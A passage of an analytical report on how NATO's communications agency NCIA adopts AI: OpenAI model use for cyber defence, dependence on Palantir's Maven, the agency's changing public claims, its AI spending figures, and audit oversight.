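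The figure is therefore good evidence that NATO went well beyond a small trial in at least one month. It does not show how many people used the models, how many weaknesses they found or whether anyone fixed them. The European Union's cyber agency, ENISA, has provided more useful numbers. Fox and Lion's *NATO uses 300 billion OpenAI tokens a month for cyber defence* (2026) reports that ENISA used OpenAI's models to find four vulnerabilities in software that EU institutions use, and that all four now have published fixes. A broader European review with several companies' models produced 88 possible issues, of which the software's maintainers confirmed 95%. If NCIA published similar counts, readers could judge whether the tokens were put to good use.

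NCIA seems to be working out the costs as it goes. Fox and Lion quotes Browne as saying that the agency will learn more about token consumption and the economics of AI models as it expands their use. This purchase differs from Maven because the bill can grow with every query, and NCIA may not know in advance how much its customers will want.

NATO operators also built and deployed AI agents with OpenAI's help during a training exercise in November, according to Tucker (2026) in *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI*.

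### Is NATO becoming dependent on American suppliers?

Maven and the OpenAI models both come from American companies. In a brief on AI and a more European NATO, the Estonian think tank ICDS (2026) argues that European allies must be able to use AI, especially advanced models, in defence without the United States. One of its concerns is that US policy now puts speed first and rejects regulatory limits, so Europeans can no longer safely assume that AI-enabled weapon systems bought from the US will follow the principles the allies agreed.

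Allies' access to AI models is also a concern. The Next Web's *US control of frontier AI hangs over NATO’s Ankara summit* reported in the summer of 2026 that the US government decides which allies may use the models most capable in cybersecurity. The US had alternated between export controls and wider access, which frustrated European governments.

Some of those governments are looking for alternatives. The Dutch House of Representatives called for a replacement for Palantir within two years, and France tried out its own AI command system, Arcadia, during a NATO exercise. A French general asked whether his country should "adopt Maven blindly". Poland, by contrast, signed its own contract for Maven, as Adamowski (2026) reported on 30 November in *Poland picks Palantir's Maven to power military decision-making with AI*. Poland and NATO should find it easier to exchange data between their systems,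 but a problem at Palantir would now affect both.

David has given the most direct reply on NATO's behalf. He told AFCEA that NATO owns all the data in Maven, runs the system on its own servers in its own data centre, and controls every software update, which he called "full sovereignty". His colleague Ash Lubecke added that Maven can enforce the limits a country sets on its data, for example by keeping an image out of targeting work if the country supplied it on that condition.

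NATO also has some choice of models. Maven supports models from the French company Mistral and from Meta, and David says his team has integrated products from French, German, Finnish and British companies.

This is a good answer to the fear that an American company could read NATO's secrets or change the software overnight, but it is less reassuring about a loss of support. NATO can refuse an update from Palantir but may not be able to write one itself. If the US government forbade the company to help, Maven might keep running for a while with nobody to repair it.

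A Palantir employee told AFCEA that the alliance owns all the MSS NATO software. If that includes the source code and the right to change it, NATO could hire another company to take over, but it would have far fewer options if it holds only a copy and a licence. Which of these applies depends on the contract. Under the 2025 policy, which came too late for the original Maven purchase, a supplier normally keeps the rights to software it developed beforehand, and buyers must consider export controls and the risk of being locked in to one supplier.

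Dependence on Palantir will probably grow if Maven succeeds. David says Maven's labels follow NATO standards, which should make the data easier to move elsewhere. The applications that staff have built on Palantir's platform would be harder to move, and NCIA could cite compatibility with Maven to justify buying from Palantir again without a competition. The air command contest is a chance to avoid this, since Palantir has to compete there with Anduril, another American company, and Athea, a French one.

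David's reply does not cover the OpenAI arrangement, under which the company provides access to its models. If OpenAI or the US government withdrew that access, NATO's defenders could lose the models immediately. They would probably find a substitute sooner than ACO could replace Maven, because the European software review had already used models from several companies for similar work. But if the US government restricted all the best American models simultaneously, NATO would have to use weaker ones.

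## How has the agency described its contribution, and what can be checked?

NCIA's annual report for 2021 has little more than a paragraph on AI in about 60 pages, while the report for 2025 mentions AI in its first sentence. NCIA has become much more confident about AI in public, but it has published few facts that an outsider could use to check whether that confidence is justified.

### From one AI project to the opening sentence

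NCIA's 2021 report is dated October 2022, a year after ministers agreed the AI strategy, but it does not name the strategy. Its passage on data science is mostly about DIANA, the planned innovation accelerator. NCIA had contributed to DIANA's draft charter and expected to help buy, integrate and maintain what DIANA produced. The report's summary also mentions an AI project for NATO headquarters but does not give its name or purpose. The report describes ACT as a customer and a partner in experiments, but does not connect it with the strategy.

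NCIA's magazine, *NITECH* (2021), gave more detail in two interviews published that December, though neither interviewee mentioned ACT. The interview with Antonio Calderon, the acting Chief Technology Officer, credits his team with contributing to the approval of the AI strategy and the data policy. This directly claims a part in the strategy's origins, but the team could have drafted text or only commented on it. In the other interview, the data scientist Arvid Kok described "exploring and explaining" AI models as part of the strategy. He meant checking them for bias and poor performance, which is close to what the Principles of Responsible Use require.

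Kok was presenting Sandi, the classified environment for AI models, which had just received initial approval to operate. He gave the example of analysts at NATO's lessons-learned centre, who could ask his team to tune a model on data from exercises. The model would pick out useful lessons, and the analysts would explore them on a dashboard instead of reading everything. Kok thus described the tool's users, data and purpose in more detail than NCIA has given about its newer planning assistant. NCIA was still demonstrating Sandi to ACO's deputy commander in July 2026. This could indicate steady use or slow progress, and a count of the models that had moved from Sandi into daily work would help determine which.

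For the next few years NCIA mostly wrote about AI as one technology among several. In its 2022 annual report it called itself the "principal provider of digital solutions" for NATO's communications and information needs. At a symposium in Riga in April 2023, Calderon spoke about data and resilience. In its account of the event, NCIA (2023) listed AI alongside cloud computing and zero-trust security (which checks every user and device instead of trusting those already inside a network). It described the benefits as still to come, writing that these technologies "will allow" the alliance to become more resilient. NCIA did give ACT a role in this account, writing that the two organisations were working closely to collect and analyse data from dozens of sources. By 2024, NCIA's *NITECH* listed AI first among the topics for that year's NATO Edge, the agency's industry conference.

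NCIA's tone changed in January 2025, when it announced masterclasses for NATO's senior staff. NCIA (2025) called AI a "force multiplier" and stated that NATO was already using several tools built by the agency's data science team. It also published its first figures on AI projects and investment. In May, Ludwig Decamps, then General Manager, told a meeting of more than 150 legal experts that AI was "a present reality today", according to NCIA (2025). Speakers from Palantir, Microsoft and the International Committee of the Red Cross joined panels on the law of AI in intelligence, cybersecurity and war. Others discussed liability and procurement. NCIA's announcement lists these subjects but no conclusions, so it is evidence that the agency took the legal questions seriously but doesn't establish that it had answered them.

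In the 2025 annual report, published in July 2026, NCIA went further, claiming that Maven had "directly strengthened decision advantage for NATO forces". It gave no measurement to support this, such as how long a planning task took before and after. The agency cited the Principles of Responsible Use but, as in 2021, not the AI strategy they come from. At about a dozen pages, the report is much shorter than the 2021 edition and has no equivalent of its section on audits, list of the agency's main risks or customer survey results. It came out three months earlier in the year, however, and still compares service levels with their targets.

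By 2026 NCIA was presenting itself above all as an organisation that delivers. Its *NATO Edge 26 Factsheet* (2026) uses the phrase "technology and cyber capability delivery hub". NCIA's *Why your organization needs to be at NATO Edge 26* (2026) gives the purpose of the November conference in İzmir as connecting operational requirements with industry and speeding up delivery. Dylan Browne opened the conference on 17 November. Haberler's *NATO EDGE 2026 İzmir'de başladı, NCIA Genel Müdürü savaşa hazırlık uyarısı yaptı* (2026) reported that he described the alliance's test as whether it was ready to fight tonight. According to EconoTimes' *NATO Agency Chief Urges Faster Military Technology Adoption* (2026), he also said that NATO leaders had agreed to adopt advanced AI models and build a transatlantic warfighting cloud. Browne was speaking to suppliers, whom he asked to deliver on time and within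 budget, and that audience probably explains some of the difference from Calderon's technical interview five years earlier.

### Fifteen projects, one billion and 2.7 billion

NCIA's most specific AI figure is that 20 of its data scientists and engineers had delivered 15 AI projects to 11 NATO entities since 2018. That is roughly two projects a year over about seven years. The count starts more than three years before ministers agreed the strategy. If the team worked at a steady pace, about half of the projects predate the strategy, so they can't be credited to it.

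The January 2025 announcement does not name the projects or define "delivered", so a project could be a tool that hundreds of people use every day or a one-off analysis that ended with a presentation. The 11 entities the team had reached are about a quarter of the 41 that NATO's Chief Information Officer counted in the wider organisation in 2021, assuming both counts define "entity" the same way. NCIA did not update the figures in its 2025 annual report, so it is impossible to tell whether the pace has risen since.

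In the same announcement, NCIA wrote that NATO was "investing over €1 billion in AI-enabled capabilities". It did not give a period, a budget or a list of programmes. The whole organisation to which NCIA belongs had expenses of €1,069 million in 2024, including satellite links and salaries, so the figure cannot be NCIA's own spending on AI for one year. It may cover many years or include spending by other NATO bodies.

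The total may also depend on how NCIA interprets "enabled". Suppose NATO buys a surveillance system for 300 million EUR, including 6 million for software that recognises objects in its pictures. A generous count would include all 300 million because the system as a whole is AI-enabled, while a strict count would include only the software. Both methods are defensible, but NCIA has not said which it used.

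At NATO Edge, Browne cited 2.7 billion EUR of business opportunities over two years. This is a forecast of what NCIA might buy, not money it has spent. It covers cybersecurity, cloud services, command and control, and space as well as AI, and EconoTimes does not break the total down by area.

In the December 2021 magazine, the agency's Director of Acquisition expected more than 500 million EUR of new opportunities over the next 18 to 24 months. She separately listed another 400 million for air command and missile defence, and about 200 million a year through existing agreements, which brings the total to about 1.3 billion over two years. If Browne's figure of 2.7 billion includes all these kinds of purchase, the forecast has roughly doubled, although 2.7 billion is about five times the 500 million alone.

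NCIA awarded contracts worth 500 million EUR in 2021, 927 million in 2024 and 1.27 billion in 2025. The new forecast averages 1.35 billion EUR a year, about 6% above the 2025 level, and some of the opportunities it counts will presumably never become contracts. The forecast is plausible, but it is evidence of heavy purchasing more than of a shift towards AI.

### What do the auditors check?

The International Board of Auditors for NATO (IBAN) independently checks NCIA's accounts. The North Atlantic Council appoints the board's six members from candidates put forward by member countries, and the board answers only to the Council. Each year it examines whether the financial statements of the agency's parent organisation fairly present assets, income, cash and use of the budget. It also looks for signs that staff spent money without authorisation or broke NATO's financial and personnel rules.

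The auditors gave the 2024 accounts an unqualified opinion, meaning that they accepted them without reservation. According to NATO's *IBAN Audit Report on the 2024 Financial Statements* (2025), they had found material errors in the first version, and the organisation asked to correct them. Without the corrections, the opinion would have been qualified. The final accounts show a deficit of 163 million EUR, which equals a write-down in the value of equipment and stock.

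The auditors also made four recommendations:

- NCIA should agree with ACO, or get approval from member countries, to transfer control of deployable communications equipment to its users.
- It should improve how it calculates and discloses losses in the value of its stock.
- It should automate and better control its estimates of the cost of finishing projects, which affect how much revenue it records.
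- It should improve its management of IT risks and its IT governance.

Unqualified opinions are normal at NATO, where 21 of the 22 reporting bodies received one on their financial statements for 2023 (NATO, 2025). NCIA's is still an improvement on its qualified opinion for 2020, when the auditors objected to how it accounted for its assets.

These audit findings provide little information about AI. Auditors can establish that NCIA had permission to buy a planning assistant, paid the agreed price and recorded the software at the right value, but the accounts would still be correct if the assistant overlooked nine bridges on a convoy's route. The recommendation on IT risk is the most relevant, because weak risk management could affect an AI system like any other, but the auditors' summary does not mention AI.

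IBAN can ask more relevant questions in a performance audit. Its mandate includes checking whether NATO bodies carry out their activities with "efficiency, effectiveness and economy", and it has audited NCIA on this basis before. NATO's *IBAN Special Report* (2016) addressed the need to ensure that a transition programme improved the agency's performance. In 2021 IBAN examined how NCIA estimated the effort behind its service rates, and a later audit covered NATO's deployable assets. The closest model for an audit of AI work is NATO's *IBAN Performance Audit Report on the Assessment of Outcomes and Benefits*, which examined what projects funded by the NATO Security Investment Programme had achieved. That report predates the AI strategy, and IBAN does not appear to have published anything similar since on NCIA's AI, data or digital transformation work.

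NATO's auditors may not assess the agency's AI tools soon. Across the whole of NATO, they undertook one performance audit in 2023, according to NATO (2025), and issued one report in 2024. NATO's *IBAN Annual Activity Report 2024* (2025) records that 39% of auditor posts were vacant at the end of 2024. The auditors had also scheduled only 12% of eligible requests to audit investment projects within a year, against a target of 90%. The Council reasonably asked them to put more resources into those audits, but this leaves fewer people to assess whether AI tools are worthwhile.

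Customer surveys are another possible source of evidence. In a 2021 satisfaction survey that the polling company Ipsos ran for NCIA, 61% of respondents were very or fairly satisfied. Only 24% of the 608 people invited replied (about 146), and nearly half of those were the agency's own internal customers. The published results do not separate AI from other services, but outsiders would learn more about AI's usefulness from a few questions about it in a survey like this than they can from the financial audit.

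### What could NCIA publish?

NCIA has good reasons to withhold some facts. An enemy who knew how often a missile defence tool missed its target, or which kinds of image caused it to make errors, could exploit those weaknesses. Even a list of data sources could reveal what NATO can see. In January 2025, NCIA named handling classified information as one of the main challenges of AI. Commercial confidentiality is another reason, because a supplier may offer a lower price if its other customers will not hear about it.

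These reasons do not explain all of the missing information. NCIA has published the price of HERMES, a 24 million EUR contract for laptops that can handle information up to NATO Secret. It has also disclosed that it trained 179 people at nine locations to use DEMETER, the land command software, and that it supplied Ukraine with around 15,000 acoustic sensors for detecting drones. If it can give these figures for equipment used in secret work or in a war, it could probably give similar ones for a tool that searches documents.

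NCIA could start by publishing a list of the 15 projects, giving each one's customer, delivery year and approximate cost, whether it is still used, and by how many people in a typical month. If even the customer is sensitive, the agency could publish totals, such as the number of projects still running. It could also publish its total spending on AI software, separate from the cost of the larger systems that contain it.

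Measuring effects would take more work. To show that the lessons-learned tool saves time, for instance, NCIA would need to know how long analysts took to review an exercise without it. Someone would have to record that before the tool is introduced, or have a second group of analysts do the same review without it.
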